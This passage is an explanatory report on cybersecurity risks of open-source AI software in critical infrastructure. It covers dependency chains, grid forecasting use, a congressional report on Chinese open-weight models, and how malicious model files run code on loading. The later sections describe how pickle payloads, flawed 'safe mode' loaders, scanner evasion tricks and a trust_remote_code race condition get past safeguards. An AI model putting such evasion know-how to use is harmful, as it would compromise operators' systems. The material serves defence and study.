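# Cybersecurity risks from open-source AI software in critical infrastructure

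## What is open-source AI software, and what is the worry about it?

Open-source AI software is code for building, running or connecting AI models that anyone may read, use and change. Companies, universities and volunteers publish it for free, mostly on the site GitHub, and other developers build products on top of it. Two well-known examples are PyTorch, which researchers use to train models, and vLLM, which companies use to serve models to customers. According to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), almost any production system today, including AI systems, can be traced back to open-source components.

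Many products contain the same code, so a mistake in one popular component, or deliberate sabotage of it, can affect many organisations. This is most serious when those organisations run critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, health care and finance, whose failure would badly harm a society.

### Open code and open weights

In AI, "open" can describe a model's weights as well as code. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. No programmer writes them, and nobody can work out what a model will do by reading them, the way people often can with source code.

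An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training code and data are public. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without their training code and under a licence that restricts their use. The OECD's *AI openness* reports that more than half of commercially available foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) were open-weight in 2025.

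In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) called the meaning of open-source AI contested and proposed a scale. On that scale, "open source AI" requires the weights, the code to run the model and the code that trained it, all under an unrestricted licence. It also requires the training data, or a detailed description of the data if sharing it is illegal or technically impossible. "Open weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them. If the licence limits who may use the model or for what, the model is "weights available AI", a label that would apply to Llama.

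For security, a model's licence matters less than whether people can download it. A hospital that runs Llama on its own machines has a copy of the model that Meta cannot take back, whether or not Llama is labelled open source. If a developer discovers a defect after release, it can publish a better version, but users have to choose to install it.

### The layers beneath one request

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant to summarise a patient's notes. The request goes first to the application, which adds instructions and fetches the notes. Many developers write this layer with LangChain, an open-source library for linking prompts, documents and outside tools.

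The application sends the assembled text to a gateway, which controls which model version handles each client's requests. Envoy is a widely used open-source gateway, and LiteLLM does a similar job for AI services. Attackers hijacked LiteLLM early in 2026 to steal credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system).

An inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests to it, runs behind the gateway. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how the server handles a request. The server gives the request an identifier, cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words, each with a number) and puts it in a queue. A scheduler picks the requests to run next. The model then processes the tokens and computes a score for every possible next token, and the server selects one according to its settings. This cycle repeats until the answer reaches a length limit or a stop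 signal. The server turns the new tokens back into text as it goes.

If the hospital wants the summary in a fixed format, such as a form with set fields, vLLM relies on an outside library like xgrammar to rule out tokens that would break the format. Software that another program needs is called a dependency. The hospital's software depends on vLLM, which in turn depends on xgrammar, so xgrammar is a transitive dependency, and the hospital's developers may never have heard of it.

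vLLM runs the calculations in each cycle with PyTorch, a framework. Frameworks are libraries that supply the common operations for training and running models. When the server starts, it also loads the model file, which holds the weights. The hospital's developers probably got that file from a model hub, a site for downloading models and datasets. The main hub is Hugging Face, which has an open-source Hub library for downloading files.

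PyTorch in turn sends the heavy arithmetic to graphics processors through a driver, the software an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware. Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, publishes the kernel part of its Linux driver as open source, but most of CUDA, the software PyTorch uses to reach the chip, is closed. The bottom layer is the operating system, usually Linux, which is open source.

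An attacker can start at any of these layers. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Public catalogues give each known vulnerability a CVE number and often a severity score from 0 to 10. Flaws that allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands on someone else's machine, tend to get high scores. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through a component or supplier they trust. The hospital in the example may therefore install the malicious code itself, as a routine update. The model file can also contain threats, such as a model backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears.

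### How much code is involved

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, tried to measure how much open-source software AI systems use. They listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product, and had a large language model propose open-source candidates for each. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. The final list had 48 projects, including PyTorch and vLLM, with at least one for every job and each fixed at a released version.

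They then traced the dependencies with package managers, the tools that install a program together with whatever it needs. The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including the packages that those need in turn, at every level, the total came to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and nearly four times as much, another 309 million lines, comes in indirectly through dependencies, for a total of about 392 million.

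The stack is a representative example, and another team could fill the same jobs with other projects and get a different total. The 48 projects also cover data collection and training, which a hospital that downloads a finished model can skip, so few operators would run all of them. However, Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for components in C and C++, and their dependency graph omits reliance on Linux and graphics drivers that appears only when a program runs. The total could therefore be much too high or much too low for any particular operator. It measures the code that operators install and have to trust, not the number of flaws in it, and some of that code may never run.

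About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code chosen for the measurement belong to general-purpose software for packaging, deploying and monitoring programs. Most of the code in this "AI stack" therefore has no particular connection with AI, and ordinary bugs in it are as dangerous as they would be anywhere else.

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined three popular frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and found dozens of ordinary programming mistakes, such as loops that never end and writes beyond the end of a memory buffer. Fifteen of these received CVE numbers. All 15 were in packages the frameworks depended on, and 11 were in a single library, OpenCV, which Caffe and the tested version of Torch both used to read images. The overlap is partly a result of the team's choice to test a version of Torch with OpenCV added, because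 the default version read few image formats. A specially made sound file caused a TensorFlow sound classifier to hang, and a malformed image gave the researchers remote control of a machine running a Caffe sample program. In a much larger survey, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities in such tools. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions among developers of AI projects. A close reading of 753 of them identified 32 types of issue, with incompatible dependencies and unsafe loading of files among the most frequent.

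### The worry as an argument

The concern about critical infrastructure rests on three premises:

1. AI systems share components. Organisations with nothing else in common run the same frameworks, inference servers and model files.
2. Essential services are coming to rely on AI systems built from those components.
3. More capable AI raises both the chance of a breach and its cost.

If all three hold, one flaw could harm many essential services at about the same time, and the danger grows as AI improves.

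The evidence for the first premise is good. The OpenCV flaws of 2017 are a small example, and model files now spread much more widely than that library's bugs did. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), by the Adelaide team that also studied developer discussions, traced models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, 16,977 were flagged, and 3,757 of those appeared in the code of more than 5,000 open-source projects. One small model for judging the sentiment of a text had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories, and other developers had adapted 24 more models from it. These figures show how widely a single file can spread, although a flag does not prove sabotage and a model's name in a repository does not prove that anyone runs it.

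The second premise is about adoption, and it depends heavily on what "rely" means. A water company that drafts letters with AI would lose little but data and time in a breach. The stakes are higher if the AI connects to operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories stress that a deployed model is one component among sensors, databases and other software. An intruder who reaches the model could disrupt whatever depends on it without stealing anything, by slowing it down or flooding its operators with false alarms. Smith and Ingram warn that such failures could cascade.

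The third premise makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that AI makes successful attacks more likely by helping attackers find and use flaws. AI also helps defenders, so the net effect is not obvious. The second is that attacks can do more harm as AI becomes more capable, because people give more capable systems more to do. For example, an AI agent, which uses tools to take actions such as running commands or changing files, needs permissions that a simple chatbot does not, and whoever hijacks the agent may gain those permissions.

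Even if all three premises are true, disaster does not necessarily follow. An attacker still has to reach the flawed component, and many operators may not use the feature that contains the flaw. Sharing also spreads repairs, but only to those who install them, as the long clean-up after Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a Java logging library, showed. The first premise is about sharing rather than openness, so a closed product that everyone bought would satisfy it equally well. Openness matters because the code is free to copy and because both attackers and defenders can read it.

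A simple product keeps the parts of the worry separate:

**expected harm = chance of a breach × number of systems reached × harm per system**

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The product above splits severity into the number of systems harmed and the harm to each. Sharing affects how many systems a breach reaches. Reliance by essential services mainly affects the harm per system, and more capable AI affects both that harm and the chance of a breach. As an invented example, suppose a component has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year, and a breach would reach 1,000 systems and cost each $200,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. Doubling both the chance and the harm per system raises it to $8 million. Halving any one factor halves the expected harm, so on paper, halving the number of systems a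 breach reaches is worth as much as making the breach half as likely.

However, the factors are linked. A popular component is a more attractive target, so the chance of an attack probably rises with the number of systems an attacker can reach through it. Harm per system can also rise with that number, since a hospital cannot divert patients to a nearby one that is also down.

The average also doesn't show whether systems fail separately or together. If each of the 1,000 systems had its own component with a 1% yearly chance of a breach, about ten would fail in a typical year and the other 990 could help out. If all 1,000 shared one component with the same 1% chance, the average would still be ten a year, but all of them would fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none would fail in the other years. The second case is an extreme form of systemic exposure, in which one flaw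 or breach can harm many organisations at about the same time.

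## How far do essential services depend on it?

A flaw in open-source AI software threatens an essential service only if the service depends on that software. Some energy companies use open-source AI code every day to forecast supply and demand. There is much less evidence that such code controls physical equipment, and the best-known adoption figures come from other kinds of business.

### Where AI runs in an industrial system

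Engineers often describe industrial systems with the Purdue model, which ranks computers and devices by how close they are to the physical process. In a waterworks, for example, the pressure sensors and pumps are at level 0. A controller at level 1 starts a pump when the pressure drops. Staff monitor that one process from screens at level 2, and systems at level 3 cover the whole site. Billing and email run on the business networks at levels 4 and 5.

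In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI uses at each level:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
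| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | The devices supply data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small pre-trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Models predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators |
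| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents help with office work, and other tools search company and equipment data for threats |

Companies mostly use predictive models at levels 0 to 3. These models learn from past measurements to estimate a number or choose a category, such as whether a motor's vibration is normal. Companies use language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from their equipment.

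This division affects where a flaw matters. A forecasting model may need PyTorch or scikit-learn, a popular open library for simpler kinds of machine learning, but it doesn't need vLLM, which serves language models. A flaw in vLLM would therefore mostly affect business networks.

The table mixes established uses with potential ones, and the guidance has no figures on how many operators have adopted any of them.

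### What happens when the AI fails

The consequences of a failure depend mainly on whether the AI advises people, acts on equipment, or does office work on a network that also connects to equipment.

When advisory AI stops working, staff go back to older methods, and the service usually continues at a higher cost. Wrong advice can be worse than none, because people may act on it before anyone notices the mistake. In a fictional example in the guidance, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the main risk is that the operator replaces parts too early. If the system missed a fault, the operator could lose a generator. Operators can also grow more dependent on the advice over time. CISA and its partners warn that operators may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and that false alarms may distract them from real ones.

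AI that acts on equipment can cause physical harm. A wrong output might close a valve or disconnect a neighbourhood. The agencies warn in their guidance that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that linking automatic actions more tightly raises the risk of cascading failure. If the AI stops, the outcome depends on whether conventional automation or a person can take over, and the agencies recommend having such a fallback. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

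When office AI fails, paperwork is delayed but the equipment keeps running. The greater danger is that an intruder could take over the office AI and use its connection to reach the equipment. The agencies therefore prefer designs that send data to the AI but give it no connection back to the equipment. Sometimes an attack on office systems alone is enough to stop a service. In May 2021, after ransomware hit its business network, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major American fuel pipeline for several days as a precaution.

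### Open code in energy forecasting

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain. Its control room has to forecast solar output because that affects how much reserve capacity it needs to buy. Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company, built a model for this purpose called PVNet, which combines satellite images, weather forecasts and recent solar output. The company's code is fully open source, according to pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025).

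According to NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the forecasts were on one of the control room's large screens for over two years, where engineers consulted them daily, and are now part of normal operations. Errors of a gigawatt occurred on 23% of days with the earlier forecast and 5% with the new service. Using a rule of thumb, NESO roughly estimates that better demand forecasts save over £40 million a year, and that buying less reserve will save up to £30 million more. LF Energy's *Creating an Open Source Global Solar Forecast and Dashboard* (2026) reports that one of the developers said at a conference that year that the exact effect is hard to measure because running a grid involves so many decisions.

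The Hugging Face model card for Open Climate Fix's *PVNet2* lists PyTorch as the model's framework. Anyone can download the weights of a companion model, *pvnet_v2_summation*. Neither model's page identifies the exact version used in the control room, but NESO confirms that PVNet is in production there. This is good evidence that a national grid operator uses a PyTorch-based model in its daily work.

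The grid can run without the forecast, at least for a while. NESO reports that the service was available over 99.5% of the time, which allows up to 44 hours of downtime a year. A wrong forecast would be worse than a missing one. If it greatly overstated solar output, NESO might buy too little reserve and have to find replacement power at short notice. Eight energy traders and smart-home operators use the same forecast, so the error could affect their decisions too.

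The project also had ordinary software problems. NESO reports that small pieces of code broke in a leap year and that secure login was harder to build than expected. For one forecast, the developers used open-source packages that had not yet been officially released, so they had to do more checking for bugs.

In the Netherlands, the grid operator Alliander forecasts congestion with OpenSTEF, an open-source library that it develops with other companies. LF Energy, the open-source energy foundation that hosts the project, says on its *OpenSTEF* page that Alliander uses the library at thousands of grid locations. OpenSTEF combines past measurements with weather data and market prices to predict a range of likely loads for the next hours or days. It works with any model that follows scikit-learn's conventions.

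Large parts of the Dutch grid are full, and thousands of customers are waiting for a connection. LF Energy's *The Value of Open Source Short-term Energy Forecasting* (2025) describes how Alliander uses the forecasts to get more out of the cables it has:

- It predicts overloads a day or two ahead, so that customers with flexible contracts can change their use in time.
- It estimates how much spare capacity there will be at each hour and offers that capacity to companies that run car chargers.
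- It fills in measurements that have not arrived yet, so that another program can estimate the load on each cable.

OpenSTEF only advises, but Alliander bases its decisions about who can draw power, and when, on that advice. The third use also makes errors harder to spot, because the estimated cable load an engineer sees may be partly a forecast. If the library consistently underestimated demand, Alliander could offer capacity it did not have.

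Some American grid projects are at an earlier stage. MeriTalk (2026) reports that, in demonstration projects, an AI model from Argonne and other national laboratories did grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. The Department of Energy is also funding tests of AI in simulated energy systems, according to ExecutiveGov. Neither report names the AI framework used.

The British and Dutch cases show that some operators depend on open-source AI code for advice, but they don't show how common this is in other energy companies, let alone in hospitals, water companies, railways or phone networks.

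### Code that arrives inside a product

An operator can also depend on open-source AI without choosing it. The Swedish company Sigholm sells software called Aurora to district heating companies, which pipe hot water from central plants to whole cities. Aurora helps them decide which plant to run and when to draw on stored heat, using heat demand forecasts from the open-source library OpenSTEF. LF Energy said in 2025 that Sigholm's software optimises over half of Sweden's district heating output, while the foundation's project page gives a figure of over 40% of district heating production in the Nordic countries.

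A heating company that buys Aurora depends indirectly on OpenSTEF. Sigholm has spoken publicly about using the library and has contributed improvements to it. Customers of a less open vendor would have more trouble finding out what their product contains.

According to the guidance from CISA and its partners, vendors are also building AI into some industrial devices, and this AI may need an internet connection to work. One example is a model that predicts changes in the grid's frequency. The agencies expect more devices in which AI can help modify how equipment runs. They warn that buyers could be unaware of functions that connect to outside systems if a vendor is not open about them, and advise buyers to ask for a list of the software components and the location of any models.

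The origin of an open-weight model is especially easy to lose track of, because a company can download the model, train it further and sell it under a new name. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), it disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Until then, a programmer at a power company could have used Composer 2 without knowing that it was built on a Chinese model.

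### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China conclude that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. They attribute this to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American models. Composer 2 is one of the main examples in their report, which the committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published on November 20, 2026.

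During the seven-month investigation, the committees requested documents and received briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and reviewed records of how the companies had evaluated models. They also heard from AI developers, security executives and federal agencies, partly in classified briefings.

Airbnb uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer support. It has since said that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that American providers host the few Chinese ones, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The food delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks that model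 files have not changed.

The report's broadest figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many AI models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because it leaves out companies that run a model on their own machines. The data is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out the many customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who buy from those companies directly. The 60% is therefore a poor estimate of the share in the American economy as a whole.

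The report's 12 recommendations include building up American open-weight models, setting a standard for tracing where models come from, and creating an AI bill of materials, which lists what an AI product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairs also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for these models.

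None of the three companies runs a power grid, a waterworks or a hospital. The case for restrictions in critical infrastructure relies on earlier Chinese products, such as DJI drones, which became common among operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines before Washington restricted new ones. That history makes it plausible that cheap AI models will spread among utilities, but it doesn't show that they have. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley quotes, predicts that utilities as well as companies will ignore security to get a lower initial cost.

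The report also describes breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an AI tool running on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This case concerns an attacker's use of an open model, so it doesn't show whether banks depend on such models.

Uren finds the report vague about the specific risks of using Chinese models, since any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. But an operator can hardly check for such problems in a model it does not know it has.

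### What is not known

Neither the agencies' guidance nor the House report measures how many essential services use open-source AI, or for what. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. General adoption figures, such as OpenRouter traffic, don't show how far essential services depend on open-source AI either. They exclude a small predictive model inside a pump controller or a language model on a hospital's own servers, because neither sends requests through OpenRouter. A utility could also generate a lot of OpenRouter traffic while using AI only to draft letters.

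A useful survey would cover which AI components and versions operators run, at which Purdue level, whether the AI can change equipment settings, and how long the service could continue without it. The guidance already advises operators to keep an inventory of their AI components and of other components that rely on them. These inventories would provide much of this information for individual companies, but a national estimate would require a regulator or another body to collect and compare them. The House chairs' bill of materials would make it easier to trace models to their developers, but operators would still have to work out what happens when a model fails.

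## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

An operator downloads a model as one or more files, which a program then loads to produce a working model. In several common formats, a file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the program carries out those instructions as it loads the file. Whoever made the file can therefore run commands on the operator's machine before anyone asks the model a question.

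### A file made of instructions

A model in a computer's memory is a set of linked objects, such as layers, settings and large tables of weights. To save or send the model, a program has to convert those objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. Rebuilding the model from the bytes is called deserialization. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight ways of saving models that let an attacker put code into the file.

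The best known of these formats is pickle, which comes with Python, the main language of AI software. Pickle can save almost any Python object, and PyTorch uses it for its own model files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which a small interpreter in Python carries out in order. Some instructions create a number or a piece of text, while others fetch a function from an installed library and call it.

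That second kind is useful because the best way to restore a table of weights may be to call a function that reads it from disk. The saved file then has to name that function, but the interpreter will fetch any function the file names, even one unrelated to models.

Suppose someone makes a harmless model file that prints the word "hello" when it loads:

1. The user's program calls PyTorch's loading function. The file is usually an archive, so PyTorch first finds the pickle instructions inside it and passes them to the interpreter.
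2. The first instruction names Python's ordinary print function. The interpreter fetches the function and puts it on a stack, which is a pile of items waiting for use.
3. The next instructions put the text "hello" on the stack and package it as input for a function.
4. Another instruction takes both items off the stack and calls the function with that input. The word "hello" appears on the screen.
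5. The remaining instructions build an ordinary model. The last one stops the interpreter, and the program receives the model.

An attacker would replace the print function with one that runs operating-system commands. The model could still work normally, so the user might notice nothing. The commands run with the same permissions as the program that loaded the file. On a hospital's server, those permissions could include access to patient records and credentials for other systems.

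According to Kellas and colleagues, people have warned publicly about pickle since 2011, and researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control. Insiders can use the same method. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to developers, cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who attacked large training runs, partly by putting exploits into saved model files. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

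The risk extends beyond language models to scikit-learn models, because the usual ways of saving them also rely on pickle. Energy companies use models of this type for forecasting. A company that loads only models it trained itself is much safer than one that downloads them, because an attacker would first have to tamper with the company's storage. Some AI servers also send each other pickled messages over a network, which exposes them to the same weakness even when no model file is involved.

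### How common is pickle now?

Hugging Face keeps a model's files on a page called a repository. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted file types in 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained pickle files. Repositories with pickle files and no safer copy had more than 400 million downloads a month.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found that 9.3% of the 10,023 used pickle. This suggests that most developers of new models have moved to other formats. The count excludes repositories created before July 2025, so it doesn't show whether older pickle files are still in use. The two teams also identified pickle files in different ways, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, one of the newer pickle files, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

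### A format that holds only data

The simplest remedy is a file format that contains no instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file lists the size and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loader copies the weights into memory and never calls a function named in the file, so step 4 in the example has no equivalent.

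Independent auditors have examined the Safetensors format, and Kellas and colleagues describe it as secure. It became a PyTorch Foundation project in April 2026. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), calls it one of the most widely adopted formats of its kind.

The protection covers only the weights file, but a model also needs code that defines its structure. The loading library supplies that code for standard designs. For an unusual design, the user may have to run Python code from the model's repository, and that code can do anything.

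When developers convert a model to safetensors, they often leave the pickle version next to it so that older programs still work. A program that loads the pickle copy gets no protection from the safetensors one. Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads of repositories with both formats. Safetensors also doesn't protect against a backdoor hidden in the model's weights.

### Restricted loading

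PyTorch introduced a restricted loading mode called "weights_only" in 2022 for the pickle files that remain. In this mode, the interpreter fetches only functions on a short list, mostly those needed to rebuild tables of numbers. The print function is not on the list, so the file in the example would fail at step 2. PyTorch made the mode its default in version 2.6.

Restricted loading has had at least two serious flaws. The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run commands even with this mode on. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates this flaw, CVE-2025-32434, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. According to OSV's copy of the original advisory, PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, so the flaw exposed people who had followed the official advice. Version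 2.6 fixes it.

Zhou also found the second flaw, published in January 2026. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the restricted interpreter did not properly check some of the instructions it allowed. For example, a file could declare one amount of data and contain another. A malicious file could use such mismatches to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. A shorter list of permitted functions would not have prevented this, because the error was in how the interpreter handled instructions and data. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.

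A more common problem is that restricted loading also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside PyTorch's allowlist. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month.

Some libraries deal with this by switching the protection off. For example, the text-analysis library flair disables restricted mode in its loading function because its own models need extra functions. Someone who follows the instructions for flair's English model, which has been downloaded over a million times, therefore loads it without protection, probably without knowing it.

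Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, which is much better than PyTorch's single list. But it still rejected about one in five harmless models, and users who need one of those have a reason to turn the tool off.

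### When settings become code

Loading a model without pickle can still run an attacker's code if the program turns the file's contents into code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested how well common tools prevent this. They first compared the documentation of five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model hubs. All five frameworks documented at least one way of saving a model that, by design, allowed code to run when the model was loaded. Methods that saved only numbers were safer, but users then had to get the model's code from somewhere else.

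Two tools could restore a complete model and were also advertised as offering protection: the "safe mode" in Keras, and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model's structure in JSON, a text format for structured data that contains no instructions. The team studied the source code of both tools by hand and found six new flaws, three in each. All six allowed a model file to run any code the attacker chose.

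In Keras, the JSON text names the layers that the loader should build. The loader did not check these names carefully, so a file could name a function that runs system commands in place of a layer. A fix limited the names to those from a few trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. The team then found that a file could use Keras's internal functions to switch safe mode off partway through loading. The third flaw was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without warning, when a user loaded a file in an older format.

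Skops shows users a list of unfamiliar components in a model and asks them to approve each one. In two of the flaws, the loader acted on a different name from the one listed, so a user could approve what looked like a plain number and load something dangerous. The third flaw was in a function that writes documentation for a model. If the model file was not in the Skops format, the function silently loaded it with a pickle-based tool.

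The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six, but users are slow to update. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. It added, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The Keras developers disagreed to some extent, since they fixed the third flaw after Google declined to.

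The name "safe mode" may do some harm. The team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. Respondents rated their comfort with loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 on average with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures mean little, but the size of the change is striking given what the team had found in safe mode.

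Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found similar flaws in three open-source libraries: Nvidia's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok. These libraries read a model's metadata, such as a description of its parts, to decide what to build. They all passed the metadata to the same outside library, which could run code contained in it. Storing the weights in a data-only format would not have prevented an attack, because the malicious code would be in the metadata. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports, despite its title, that there was no sign of real attacks as of December 2025. All three developers had fixed their libraries by the end of July that year.

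### What scanners miss, and what they wrongly flag

A scanner checks a model file for signs of danger without loading it. Most scanners for pickle files compare the functions that a file names with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues compared, only Hugging Face documented such scanning. It ran four scanners and showed users the most severe result as a label.

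Several weeks after its six flaws became public, the team uploaded files that exploited them, with Hugging Face's permission. Each file only opened a command window. The team also uploaded ordinary Keras models for comparison, some with a Lambda layer, a custom layer that can contain Python code.

| Uploaded files | Could they run commands? | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, three new flaws | Yes | Two "Unsafe", one without a label because a scan never finished |
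| Skops, three new flaws | Yes | Two "Safe", one "Unsafe" |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer | Yes | "Unsafe" |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, two formats | No | Both "Unsafe" |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, two formats | No | Both "Safe" |

The most worrying result is that malicious Skops files received two "Safe" labels, even though none of the scanners supported the format. The label meant only that no scanner had found anything. One scanner also relied on file extensions. It recognised a malicious pickle file with a common extension but reported "not a pickle" when the team renamed the same file. Yet 39 of the 53 people surveyed said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

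Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and two other scanners on pickle files. They checked 706 files by hand and found all of them harmless. PickleScan flagged 177 of these, about a quarter. Fickling, which accepts only a few basic functions, flagged almost every file it could read. ModelScan raised few false alarms, but it failed to scan about 30% of the files in the test.

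The same 706 files included all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the popular new repositories. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. These models use a general function for looking up part of a Python object, and attackers can use the same function. A scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish ordinary use from an attack.

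The scanners also missed real dangers. None could read seven malicious files from earlier research, which hide their pickle instructions in places that a framework checks but a scanner doesn't. Qin and colleagues found another gap. A pickle file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. If the file first changes the table, a harmless-looking number can refer to a dangerous function. ModelScan missed both test files that used this trick. PickleScan flagged them, but only because they used a component it didn't recognize.

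The team's scanner, DITTO, follows the instructions step by step without carrying out the risky ones. It then passes the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like normal steps for rebuilding a model. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

That is a large improvement, although the team assembled the test set itself, and attackers who know how DITTO works may find ways to mislead the language model. Even a 0.7% false alarm rate would produce about 67 false alarms across the 9,544 pickle files that the team found in new repositories, if all the files were harmless. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, and people who see many false alarms tend to stop checking them.

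### The switch for outside code

Some models need Python code from their own repository. Hugging Face's libraries don't run such code unless the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option. Without it, loading is supposed to stop and display an instruction to inspect the code first. Even when this safeguard works, it depends on the user's judgement, and in 2026 researchers found several ways to bypass it.

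*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound. The library had about seven million downloads a month, many of them probably by automated systems that install it repeatedly. To load a model, Diffusers first downloaded a small settings file and checked whether the model needed outside code. If not, it downloaded the rest of the repository, read the settings again from the new copy and ran whatever code they called for.

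Both requests were for the latest version of the repository. If its owner changed the settings between requests, the check examined a harmless version and the program ran a malicious one. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

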